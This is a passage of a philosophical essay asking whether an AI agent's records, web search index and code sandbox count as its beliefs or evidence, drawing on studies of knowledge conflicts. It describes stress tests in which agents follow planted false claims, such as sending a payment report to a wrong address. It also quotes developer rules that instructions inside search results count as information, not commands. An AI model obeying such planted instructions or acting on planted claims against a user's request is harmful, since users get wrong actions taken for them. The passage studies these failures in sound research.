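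GPT-5 mini's habit is less obviously a failure of constancy. A woman who knows her sister's phone number doesn't look it up, but her address book is still a constant in her life. Perhaps constancy requires an agent to consult a database only about things it doesn't already know, but an agent can't tell which of its familiar answers are out of date without checking. The courier gets the old address because the model treats the head office like any other familiar topic.

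### Following a wrong index

Giving an agent a wrong index tests whether it trusts the index. This agent's accuracy fell from 94% with 50 entries to 58% with 500. Mainen reports that it went to the page the index gave, failed to find the key there, and went back to scanning pages. At 500 entries it read fewer pages than the agent with no index and pages in random order, but it was wrong far more often, which suggests that it often gave up or answered too soon.

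The agent trusted the index automatically at first, since it acted on it without checking, but it stopped trusting the index once the key turned out to be missing. This is acceptance by default, like the alert driver's. Otto would presumably do much the same if he followed a list at the front of his notebook to the wrong page.

However, a wrong index is unusually easy to notice. A false address under the right heading would look normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares these two kinds of error in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the usual format. Even the lower figure slightly overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

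*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop querying a source they have judged useless. An agent that keeps querying such a source would meet the constancy condition but not the trust condition.

### When a record contradicts the weights

If the agent does open the record about the head office, it finds an address that conflicts with the one in its weights. Recent experiments suggest that models usually follow the supplied text when the two conflict.

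Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models questions such as who directed a certain film, each with a sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the false answer about 98% of the time. This was partly because they often didn't know the right answer, since they got only 46 to 62% of the questions right without the false statement. But they repeated the false answer almost as often on the most famous subjects, where they were more likely to know the right one.

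The models adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question themselves. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous ones, and GPT-5.5's rates were very similar. Instructions made the biggest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document only 6 to 12% of the time.

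Instructions don't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage beside the question. It scored 89.2% when the passage matched its beliefs, 71.8% when the passage contradicted them implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted them plausibly. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its beliefs than with passages that matched them. The plausible passages were realistic texts on questions with more than one defensible answer, which may be why they were harder to ignore than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences.

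The pattern is similar when an agent fetches the text itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered search results to include a plausible false answer. On average, 14 models gave the false answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. All of them could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave up correct answers 33 to 40% of the time.

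These agents sometimes doubted the text but repeated it anyway. In about half of the search runs in which two Qwen models gave the false answer, their written reasoning had mentioned the conflict. In other cases there is no sign of doubt. *FutureBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary, then named Julián Castro when it had a document containing that false answer. The researchers asked for explanations in 31 cases where it had dropped a correct answer, and none of the explanations mentioned its earlier answer.

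Models sometimes ignore a correct tool result and keep to their own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), which covers mathematical problems, reports that this accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every model and dataset tested. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025), an older model, GPT-4o, had no clear preference and was about equally likely to side wrongly with the tool or with its own memory.

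A single agent can also handle one kind of conflict well and another badly. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks, many using company-style records. In some tasks, a customer's email address matched a record but the name did not. In others, the records held both an expired and a current contact detail, or the user made a false claim about the world, such as that sushi comes from Korea. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80% of the tasks with expired contacts but 7% of those with false claims. MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 68% of the tasks with false claims but 38% of those with mismatched names.

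### How much trust a record deserves

These experiments show which source models follow, but don't establish whether that is the right choice. Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule is best everywhere. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the records are right with probability p, an agent that always follows them scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If its memory is right 70% of the time, an agent that always answers from memory averages 0.4. Following the records is better if p is above 0.7 and worse if it is below. To choose between them, an agent needs some idea of how reliable its records are, which it can't get from reading one entry.

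When the model's own answer disagrees with the supplied text, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Pham Van and Tran tested a method that makes a model rely more heavily on the supplied text the more the text changes its answer. In 267 cases where the text was wrong and the model could answer correctly without it, the model gave a wrong answer 70% of the time with the method and 20% of the time without the method.

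The right response can also differ between questions about the same database. Suppose the company's records are right 98% of the time and the model's memory of office addresses is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favor of the record are 0.98 × 0.20 to 0.02 × 0.80, or about 12 to 1. The agent should therefore believe the record about the head office.

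Now suppose the records list Lyon as the capital of France, and the model's memory for facts like that is right 99.9% of the time. The odds in favour of the record are then 0.98 × 0.001 to 0.02 × 0.999, or about 1 to 20. The agent should keep its own answer, although its general reason to trust the records hasn't changed. If it automatically endorsed every record, it would accept this error along with the correct record about the office.

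### One database, different verdicts

The company's records meet the first three conditions for the question about the warehouse. The agent can find the entry easily, regularly consults the records about such things, and accepts what it finds. The same records fail for the question about the head office because the agent doesn't consult them, even though the entry is just as easy to find and the agent would probably accept it.

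This seems right as an account of belief. The agent behaves as if it believed the old address, and only the old address explains what it tells the courier. Mainen makes a similar point when discussing Clark and Chalmers, writing that a model that ignores its index because it "already knows" the answer is a closed cognitive system rather than an extended one. But GPT-5 mini doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it nearly always searches for some kinds of fact and almost never for others.

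Mainen also suggests that an indexed file system does for a model what a larger context window would do. But the experiment with familiar entries shows that an agent can leave a file unopened, which is an important difference.

If each question is judged separately, what an agent believes may depend on small differences in wording, because these may affect whether it looks something up. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99% of the news questions that contained a cue about time, such as a year or the word "recent", and on 77 to 82% of those that didn't. The two groups contained different questions, so wording may not be the whole cause. But an agent might well look up "Where is the head office now?" and answer "Where is the head office?" from its weights. It would be odd if the agent believed the new address only when the courier said "now".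 Clark and Chalmers could treat this as an intermediate case with no definite answer.

That reply is less satisfying for evidence. If the agent's habits decided what counted as its evidence, any record that contradicted a familiar answer would be excluded, and the agent's out-of-date answers would be reasonable just because it never checked them. Perrine's example of the prejudiced scholar raised the same problem.

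The easy-availability condition gives a steadier result, because the index lets the agent find the new address in a few reads however the courier phrases the question. Mainen recommends using language models to build indexes and ordinary code to follow them. If the company's harness looked up every question this way, the agent would consult the records about the head office as regularly as those about the warehouse. It would make fewer mistakes, but the new address would be no easier to find than it was before the change.

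## A web search index

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" as a store of someone's beliefs, unless that person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". An AI agent built to answer questions by searching the web may well fit that description. It can run hundreds of searches a day, it words queries easily, and it often repeats whatever it finds.

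Such an agent searches copies of web pages that a search engine has made in advance and stored in an index. The search engine picks out a few copies for each query. The copies can be out of date, and so can the pages themselves. In an example from *When Looking Is Not Enough*, an agent sensibly checks an airline's page before booking, but the page still lists a flight that the airline cancelled an hour ago.

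### Finding the right words

Suppose a father asks an agent whether a second-hand child's car seat, the Ridgeway 3, is a good buy. The manufacturer recalled it in March because the buckle can open in a crash. The agent searches for "Ridgeway 3 car seat review", and the search tool returns five favourable reviews from last year. The recall notice ranks fourteenth for that query, so the agent never receives it. A search for "Ridgeway 3 recall" would have listed the notice first.

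The notice is in the index either way, and either search takes about a second. But the agent will find it only if it thinks to ask about recalls and chooses words that match the notice, and if the search engine ranks the notice in the top five. Otto's task is easier because he wrote his notebook and knows roughly what is in it.

Human memory also depends on cues. People who can't recall an old colleague's name may remember it as soon as they hear the first letter, and nobody concludes that they had lost the memory. So one failed query doesn't make a page unavailable.

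The test for saved notes, whether a sensible search would have found the note, also works well here. Anyone advising on a used car seat should think to check for recalls, and the obvious query finds the notice, so the notice was available. Suppose instead that the manufacturer never announced a recall, and the only warning is on a foreign regulator's list that identifies the seat by its factory code. A single search for the code would find the list, but the agent has no reason to try it, so the list isn't available in any useful sense.

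Many pages fall between these two. If each sensible query has a 30% chance of finding a page, three independent queries have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) and ten have a 97% chance. Whether a sensible search would find the page therefore depends partly on how much searching the task deserves. A question about a child's safety may deserve ten queries, which would be too many for choosing a film. In practice, an agent's queries are rarely independent. Five rewordings of "Ridgeway 3 review", for example, would probably all miss the recall notice for the same reason.

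This is awkward for anyone who counts unread pages as evidence, because whether the agent had evidence of the recall would depend on whether it should have searched once or ten times. How hard the agent should have looked seems to be a separate question from what evidence it already had.

The line is easier to draw in a test environment, where the designers control everything an agent can find. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) identifies every point at which an ordinary tool would reveal a given fact, which nobody could do for the web. In some tests it keeps selected facts, such as a payment limit, out of everything the tools return, although the limit still applies. An agent can then exceed the limit even though everything it read was true.

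The wording of a query can also decide which side of a dispute the agent finds. A search for "coffee good for the heart" tends to bring up encouraging articles, and a search for "coffee heart danger" worrying ones. If the agent would accept either set on sight, the first three conditions suggest that it already believes both. Wikforss objected that a single outdated entry would give Otto contradictory beliefs, but an agent that believed everything on the web would have millions of contradictory beliefs. Conflicting pages are less of a problem if they count as evidence rather than beliefs, since a jury can have evidence from two witnesses who disagree.

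### How often agents search

Some harnesses run a search before every answer, which easily satisfies the constancy condition. Others let the model decide whether to search. Smart and colleagues describe a method called active retrieval, in which the model first drafts an answer from its weights alone, then searches if the probabilities it gave to the words suggest that the answer is poor.

This method lets the model start its own searches, and it also helps with another doubt that Smart and colleagues raise about Digital Andy. Its store was partly redundant, because the model had already learned a good deal of Clark's philosophy in training. To discuss this doubt, they imagine that Inga remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They argue that her memory doesn't matter as long as the notebook guides what she does. It would matter if she read the notebook and then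 ignored it.

But a model that searches only when it needs to won't use most of the index. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast rarely searched for familiar facts in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's tests. Some models search too little even when they need to, as Mistral Small did on recent news. *When Looking Is Not Enough* mentions research on agents that routinely act without gathering the specific information their next step requires.

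An agent can also search too much. Suppose a model answers 99% of familiar questions correctly from its weights, and 5% of searches return a plausible false answer. If it gave up a correct answer for the false one in 56% of those cases, the average Yang and colleagues found, searching on every familiar question would change nearly 3% of its answers from right to wrong. Searching could correct at most the 1% it would otherwise get wrong, so the model would do better to answer from its weights.

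The agent that best meets the constancy condition would therefore give worse answers to easy questions. Otto doesn't have to choose between his memory and his notebook, because he doesn't remember the address. Constantly consulting the index looks reasonable for an agent only on subjects where its weights are unreliable, such as recent news.

### What developers tell models to trust

Clark and Chalmers's exceptional user also has to be trusting, but Anthropic asks its Claude models not to trust everything they find. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how it wants the models to behave, classes search results, documents and the output of other tools as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgement. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality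 or unreliable websites.

Under the guidance, Claude should accept the output of programming tools by default, which satisfies the looser reading of automatic endorsement. But it should doubt unreliable websites even before anything looks wrong, so a search index as a whole fails the condition if Claude behaves as Anthropic intends. Parts of the index might still pass, such as the official documentation for a programming language.

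Anthropic also wants Claude to treat any instructions in a search result as information, not as commands. If a web page contains an instruction to forward emails to a certain address, Claude should take note of it without obeying it. OpenAI has a similar rule in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version, which had models assume that tool outputs contain untrusted data and treat instructions in them as information. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it gives each instruction a level of authority, to settle which one models follow when OpenAI, developers and users disagree.

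A model can follow these rules about instructions, refusing every command on a web page, and still believe every factual claim there. The favourable reviews of the Ridgeway 3 contain no commands, so a rule against obeying commands on web pages would not have protected the father. Anthropic's advice about unreliable websites does concern what to believe, but Claude still has to work out which websites are unreliable.

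Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec as a whole 72% of the time, and the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures also cover things like personality and tone, so they don't measure how carefully the models treat search results.

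### How much agents trust what they find

Experiments with false search results suggest that agents are much more trusting than Anthropic's guidance recommends. The models that Yang and colleagues tested usually repeated a plausible false answer from the results, such as the name of a former German chancellor for the current one. They repeated an invented name or an implausible number less often, 37% of the time, and an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 13% of the time.

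So the models seem to filter what they read, but mostly for plausibility. This is roughly what we'd expect from an agent that accepts information by default and isn't very alert. The models also rarely pass on any doubts they have. Across the web searches and a similar test with a code tool, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user about it.

It can be reasonable to believe such results. Repeated searches returned the same false answer to each question, so they could seem to confirm it. This may be why telling six models to check conflicting results with more tool calls reduced their average rate only from 75% to 70%. Telling them to compare the results with what they already knew reduced it to 68%, but they then also got more questions wrong when the results were correct.

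Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, tested agents that could have discovered the truth. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address on a server. The agent comes across a false claim that the address is out of use and the report should go to a different one. The agent could find out that the claim is false by checking, but it sends the report to the wrong address.

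Sheng and colleagues built 55 cases of this kind from 11 types of office and software work, with misleading claims from web pages, software registries and other outside sources. They ran each case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness. The agents followed the misleading claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness, did so in 55% of its runs, and the worst in 96%.

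How often a model followed the false claim also depended on the harness. Qwen3.6-Plus followed it in 67% of runs with OpenAI's Codex harness and in about 90% with another harness, OpenClaw. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four harnesses and found that all could block risky actions, for instance by requiring approval. But none could force the agent to verify a claim before relying on it, and none reliably tracked how old a claim was.

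Even a single agent was careful in some tasks and not in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never misled in 25 runs about whether to go ahead with a database change. In the run the researchers examined closely, it read a downloaded program, recognised that running it would overwrite the decision it was meant to make, and checked the current records instead. But in 25 runs about how to connect software to a login system, it followed the false claim every time.

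Sheng and colleagues call their cases stress tests and warn against reading the 83% as a failure rate in ordinary use. They planted a misleading claim in every case and used the results of earlier runs to design later ones. An agent that accepts most of what it reads could do well on a web where misleading pages are uncommon. Still, the agent could have checked in every case, and it usually didn't. This may be partly because developers seldom look for this weakness. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize tests for rewarding agents "for performance, not for skepticism".

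Record and Miller's objection about credulous drivers also applies to these agents. If the automatic-endorsement condition is right, an agent's gullibility is a reason to treat the web as part of its mind, and training the agent to be less gullible would weaken the case for doing so.

### Rupert's telephone directory

An agent has never seen most of the pages in a search index, so nearly all of them fail the condition of past endorsement. Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) shows why this condition matters, using the example of a telephone directory service. Most adults can call one. It is always available and supplies numbers quickly, and callers accept them without checking. If the first three conditions are enough for belief, these people already have true beliefs about the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which Rupert thought was absurd.

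Requiring past endorsement would block the conclusion, because callers have never considered most of the numbers. But Clark and Chalmers doubted that belief requires past endorsement, and insisting on it creates a problem for their theory. Otto endorses an entry by consciously accepting it, which happens in his head. If that acceptance makes the entry a belief, the notebook seems to depend on an ordinary mind in a way that Inga's memory does not.

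One could also reply that the directory, like Telo's phone book, fails the condition of constancy. This reply works less well for a search agent, which may consult its index all day. If past endorsement isn't required, an agent that searched constantly and trusted everything it found would believe whatever was on any page it could easily find. A defender of the extended mind can avoid this result only if the agent is selective about when it searches or what it accepts.

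### Approving a source in advance

Perhaps an agent, or its developer, could endorse a whole source instead of each item in it. Clark and Chalmers allowed something similar for beliefs stored in other people. They suggested that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. They also quoted a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who was bad at remembering names and relied on his wife, Nell, who rarely forgot one. He presumably hadn't endorsed each name beforehand. They wrote that such cases depend on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which may exist only in specific domains.

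A developer could do the same for an agent by approving sources subject by subject. It might approve a medicines regulator on doses and a railway company on its own timetable, but not on whether trains are better than coaches. If the developer has checked the source's record, the agent has a good reason to trust it, as Carter and Kallestrup required of Otto.

However, this doesn't answer Rupert, because callers have already endorsed the telephone directory as a whole. An agent with an approved directory would still have beliefs about every number in it. Those beliefs also wouldn't be stable. If the regulator changed 40 pages overnight, the agent would have 40 new beliefs that neither it nor its developer had ever considered. Requiring past endorsement of each item was supposed to prevent this.

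Advance approval works much better as a condition on evidence, provided that it applies when the agent reads a page. The developer's check then gives the agent a reason to believe what it reads, even if the page is new. The approval doesn't need to make unread pages count as beliefs.

Current models may not make good use of such approval. Yang and colleagues labelled the altered search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told six smaller models to take the labels into account. The models repeated the false answer 72% of the time with Wikipedia or Reuters labels and 71 to 72% of the time with Reddit or X labels, compared with 75% without labels. Explicit reliability ratings had slightly more effect. The models repeated the false answer 70% of the time when the result was rated low and 75% of the time when it was rated high. A developer who wants an agent to rely only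 on approved sites would do better to have the harness filter the results.

Paul Smart is more hopeful that the Internet can extend people's minds. In a chapter described in the NDPR review, he judges new technologies by several conditions, including accessibility, trust, personalisation and reciprocity. The reviewer accepts that people's minds may not be "web-extended" yet, but finds compelling Smart's argument that the idea will seem less implausible as technology advances. Search agents already do well on accessibility.

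A web search index does less well on reciprocity, which requires influence in both directions. Otto reads his notebook and writes in it, so it changes as he learns, but an agent's searches don't change the pages in a public index. In the book under review, Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg similarly hold that a tool is part of the mind only if feedback runs reliably both ways. They say the news media support people's thinking but are not part of it.

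A developer could fix this by letting the agent keep, annotate and correct its own collection of pages. The collection might meet the conditions, since Clark and Chalmers wrote that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify even if the Internet did not. But it would be much more like the agent's saved notes than like the web.

Ben Kotzee's chapter suggests a more modest description. According to the reviewer, he seems to treat extended knowledge as knowing how to do something, so Otto would know how to find out where the museum is. This fits a search agent well, because it knows how to find out a great deal even though it hasn't learned the contents of the index.

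Kotzee's description also avoids a worry about responsibility. In another chapter, Carter, Clark and Palermos point out that ignorance is often an excuse. People who don't know CPR are not to blame for failing to give it to a stranger. If phone owners knew whatever their phones' search engines could find, they would lose this excuse and many others. Likewise, an agent whose evidence included the whole index could rarely plead ignorance. If the agent only knows how to search, it is at fault for missing the recall notice, which it had reason to look for, but not for missing the factory code on the foreign list.

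### A page the agent has already retrieved

Clark and Chalmers left open whether readers believe what is on the page in front of them before they read it. For an agent, the answer depends largely on whether the page is in its context window. Once the text is there, it can be evidence even if the index meets none of the four conditions, just as a person gets evidence from reading an unfamiliar newspaper in a waiting room.

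But retrieving a page doesn't always put its text into the context window. Many search tools first return a list of titles with short extracts. Some harnesses save a long result to a file and give the model only a pointer or a preview. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied this arrangement with agents that ran a water chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. When the harness provided an outline of each report, three GPT-5 models didn't open the report itself in 42 to 60% of runs.

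These models answered from smaller files they had created, which held the same value to more decimal places, so they had the evidence they needed without the report's text. Counting unopened documents can therefore exaggerate how much an agent has missed. The same is true on the web, where a hundred sites may copy one announcement.

Agents can also fail to use what they have found. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* reports that agents ignored solutions they had discovered in most trials, even with the settings that made them most curious. An ignored solution is still part of the agent's evidence, for the same reason that Perrine's prejudiced scholar still has the studies he never thinks about. The mistake is in the agent's reasoning, and more searching would not correct it.

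Retrieved pages differ in what they are evidence of. The claim that the payment address is out of use is false, so on Williamson's view the evidence of an agent that reads it includes at most the fact that somebody made the claim. That fact gives the agent some reason to use the other address, but the user's explicit instruction is a reason not to. Such a conflict is a good reason to check the server's current records, whether or not those records count as evidence before the agent reads them.

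In the car seat case, a small change in the ranking would make a large difference. Suppose the recall notice had ranked fifth instead of fourteenth, and the tool had returned five titles, the last of which was "Ridgeway 3 recall: buckle may open in a crash". The agent opens the four reviews and recommends the seat. It hasn't read the notice, but the title is in its context window, and the title alone is a strong reason not to recommend the seat.

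## A code sandbox that computes new answers

A code sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can write and run a program without affecting anything outside. The answer may not exist in any file until the program runs, whereas in the earlier cases somebody had written the information down before the agent looked for it.

Suppose a manager asks an agent whether the company kept its spending on suppliers below £4 million last year. The agent has the year's 10,000 invoices in its files. They come to £4,137,206.50, but nobody has added them up. The agent opens 50 invoices, finds that they average £360, multiplies by 10,000, and tells the manager that the company spent £3.6 million. A program of a few lines would have produced the right total in under a second.

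The agent hasn't read most of the invoices, so the case partly repeats the question about unread notes. To set that question aside, suppose the harness had put all 10,000 amounts into the context window. The agent would then have every figure, and those figures determine the total, but it still wouldn't have worked the total out.

### Turning a shape on the screen

Clark and Chalmers's example of Tetris players, who rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it fits a gap, is a better model for the code sandbox than Otto's notebook. The timings come from Kirsh and Maglio (1994), *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. The figure for mental rotation comes from a pilot study of only three players, but the difference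 is large.

Kirsh and Maglio also noticed that players turned shapes more often than they needed to. A shape with four orientations needs between zero and three turns to reach the right one, or 1.5 on average, and players made more than that. Kirsh and Maglio argued that some of the turns helped the players think. They called such a move an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to reduce the memory, number of steps or risk of error involved in a mental task. A pragmatic action brings the player closer to a physical goal.

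Running a program to add up the invoices fits this definition well. A model could add them one at a time in its written reasoning. But if it made a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 additions, it would have only a 37% chance of doing 10,000 additions without a mistake (0.9999^10,000). Using the program removes nearly all of those steps and most of the risk of error.

Later research casts doubt on how much good players rely on epistemic actions. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that players reversed a larger share of their moves as they improved. But Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players and found that such moves almost disappeared among the best. In one game worth over a million points, the player turned only one of 1,281 shapes further than could have been useful.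 Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray suspect that the earlier studies included no real experts. However, Clark and Chalmers's argument requires only that players sometimes turn a shape on the screen in order to think. By the parity principle, turning the shape is then part of their thinking.

Clark and Chalmers admit that this argument doesn't show that beliefs can be outside the head. Some of a player's thinking might happen on the screen even if all her beliefs are in her brain, which is why they introduce Otto next. An Edinburgh dissertation, *Functionalism and the Case for Modest Cognitive Extension* (2009), notes that people often confuse the claim about thinking with the claim about beliefs. They are easy to tell apart in Tetris, because a player who is about to press the button doesn't yet believe that the shape fits, and she wouldn't believe it yet if she were about to turn the shape in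 her head. Inga, by contrast, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. So even if the parity principle makes the sandbox part of the agent's thinking, it gives no reason to say that the agent believes the total before the program has run.

Someone could reply that people believe many things they have never worked out. Anyone who knows that the company has 10,000 invoices surely believes that it has more than 9,312. An agent with a sandbox can reach the invoices' total nearly as easily, so perhaps it already believes that too. But the same reasoning would apply to the total of any selection of the invoices. There are 2^10,000 possible selections, a number with 3,011 digits, compared with Lone's 10,000 entries in the 17 times table.

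### The conditions before the program runs

The sandbox as a tool can easily meet the constancy condition, because an agent may run a program whenever it faces a long sum. Clark and Chalmers count a calculator that is always there when needed as part of a person's "basic package of cognitive resources". But their point is about an ability to work things out. Unlike Otto's notebook, which contains the address before he opens it, the sandbox doesn't contain the total until the program runs.

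Whether an answer is easily available depends on the question. The total is easy to get if the agent thinks of writing the program. Other answers are out of reach even though the agent has everything that determines them. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can always force a win. A short program could in principle find the answer by trying every possible game, but no computer could finish running it.

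The agent can meet the automatic endorsement condition in advance if it would accept whatever figure the program printed. It can't meet the past endorsement condition, because nobody could have accepted the total before the program computed it. The functional reading of past endorsement doesn't help, since it still requires an entry that the agent had accepted and saved for that reason.

Perhaps endorsing the method could replace endorsing the result. The agent accepts the amount on each invoice and the rules of addition, which together allow only one total. If the amounts are true and the addition is correct, the total is also true. A developer's approval of a website is less closely connected to what the site publishes next, because the site may later publish something false.

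Even so, accepting the method doesn't mean accepting the result. The agent that reported £3.6 million accepted the same amounts and rules. If that were enough to endorse the total, a child who learned the rules of chess would have endorsed the right answer about White.

Endorsing the method gives the agent a reason to believe the result once the program has run, but only if the endorsement covers that particular program. For example, a company might have used the same program to add up its invoices for years, with accountants checking the results. An agent that writes a new program for each question, however, has endorsed at most the programming language.

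### Whether evidence includes what follows from it

The total might be part of the agent's evidence even if the agent doesn't yet believe it. The invoices entail the total. If evidence includes everything that follows from it, the total became part of the agent's evidence as soon as the invoices did, and running the program would add nothing to that evidence.

Many formal theories make an assumption like this, which philosophers call logical omniscience. In standard logics of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by Hintikka and points out that the assumption describes humans and computers poorly, because their ability to reason is limited.

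In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Smithies argues that perfect rationality requires certainty about every truth of logic, but not about every fact about the world. If a demon deceives a woman about her surroundings, she may still be perfectly rational, but she becomes less rational if the demon makes contradictions seem true and she believes them. Smithies concludes that everyone already has justification to believe the truths of logic, and that experience only helps people use it. He thinks the same of other truths that people can know by reasoning alone, which would include arithmetic. On this view, the program helped the agent use a justification that it already had.

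This has a strange result when combined with his access internalism. A note the agent could read with one search is not part of its evidence, because reading it takes perception. But if the 10,000 amounts are part of its evidence, the agent has full justification to believe the total, even though adding them up without a program would take thousands of steps. Someone who knows the rules of chess would likewise have full justification to believe the right answer about White. Smithies makes this easier to accept by distinguishing ideal rationality from ordinary standards that allow for people's limitations. The agent's answer of £3.6 million falls short of the ideal, but it might be reasonable by ordinary standards.

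Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, denies that the requirement applies to thinkers with limited powers. He describes a student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false. Her teacher asks about a formula that is always true and has a four-row table. It seems rational for her to be unsure at first and to become more confident with each row she completes.

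One of the main arguments for omniscience concerns betting. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the invoices total less than £4 million. It should then be willing to pay 79p for a bet that pays £1 if they do. But the amounts on the invoices add up to at least £4 million, so the agent would be accepting a bet it is bound to lose, which seems irrational.

Building on an idea of Ian Hacking's, Pettigrew answers that a choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in every situation the agent hasn't yet ruled out. Before the program runs, the agent hasn't ruled out that these invoices add up to £3.6 million, although that is mathematically impossible. Running the program rules it out, just as seeing a goat rules out situations with no goat. So for Pettigrew, an agent can learn from a calculation in much the same way as from looking. He requires omniscience only of ideal agents with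 no limits on computation or storage.

In the blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz doubts that impossible situations explain this kind of ignorance. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. A friend could explain the danger step by step, and he would already know each step. He asks what a situation in which his move was safe could have been like. It can't have been one where his opponent's bishop couldn't reach the crucial square, because he knew that it could. Similarly, if the agent thought that these invoices came to £3.6 million, it is hard to say which invoice it thought was smaller than it was.

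Schwarz concludes that the problem is access, because he had all the information but hadn't put it together in a form he could use. He compares it to retrieving something from a database that stores information in many formats and may be poorly indexed. By this comparison, the total seems more like the record in an unordered archive, which an agent can reach only with a lot of work. But unlike that record, the total isn't stored as a separate entry until the agent computes it.

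Information theory has a similar puzzle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on the two classical measures of information, applying a fixed procedure to something can't meaningfully increase the information in it. By that standard, the total adds nothing to the invoices. But the game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human using only the rules and a simple learning procedure, so it clearly learned a lot. The paper therefore proposes measures that depend on the observer's computing power. The main one concerns patterns that a model can learn from data, so it doesn't measure what a single total is worth. But the new measures support the general idea that a result can be new to one observer and redundant for another with more computing power.

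The invoices supported the true total all along, so an auditor could fairly say that the agent's own files contradicted its answer. But the agent couldn't use the total in its reasoning before calculating it. On Williamson's view, the total becomes part of the agent's evidence only when the agent knows it.

That seems the better way to judge real agents, with an exception for very short steps. An agent with three £10 invoices can hardly claim not to know that they total £30. With 10,000 invoices, the agent's mistake was to report a rough estimate as the answer when it could have run the program. How much it should have checked for the manager is a separate question, as it was with web searches.

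Logical omniscience also conflicts with a sensible response to evidence of error. Suppose the agent runs a correct program, gets the right total, and then reads a reliable report that the sandbox has been making arithmetic mistakes. The total still follows from the invoices, but the agent should now be less sure of it. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that ignoring such a warning would be dogmatic even for a thinker who never makes mistakes.

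### A faithful run of a wrong program

The output of a program can look more trustworthy than it is. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that passing information through a tool does nothing by itself to justify it. In their main example, an agent asks an "expert" tool how risky a task is. The tool is another language model, which replies "High risk". The harness records the reply as a tool result, and the agent treats it as if somebody had observed the risk. They call this "semantic laundering" because a weakly supported claim comes to look strongly supported without gaining any support.

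Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a step adds support only if it brings in new observations or new rules of inference that somebody has independently shown to be correct. They divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, provide information about the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce claims that may or may not be true. They would let an agent treat the output of observers and computations as observations, but never the output of a generator. They base this rule on an argument about how agents are designed, and ran no experiments.

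The program a sandbox runs may come from a generator, even though the sandbox seems to be a computation tool. Suppose the agent does write a program to add up the invoices. One supplier's 150 invoices, for £1,200 each, give the amount as "1,200.00". The program can't read numbers with commas and skips them without a warning, so it leaves out £180,000 and prints £3,957,206.50. The sandbox has run the program correctly, but the agent wrongly tells the manager that the company kept below £4 million. This error may do more harm than the estimate, because people are less likely to doubt a figure that is exact to the penny.

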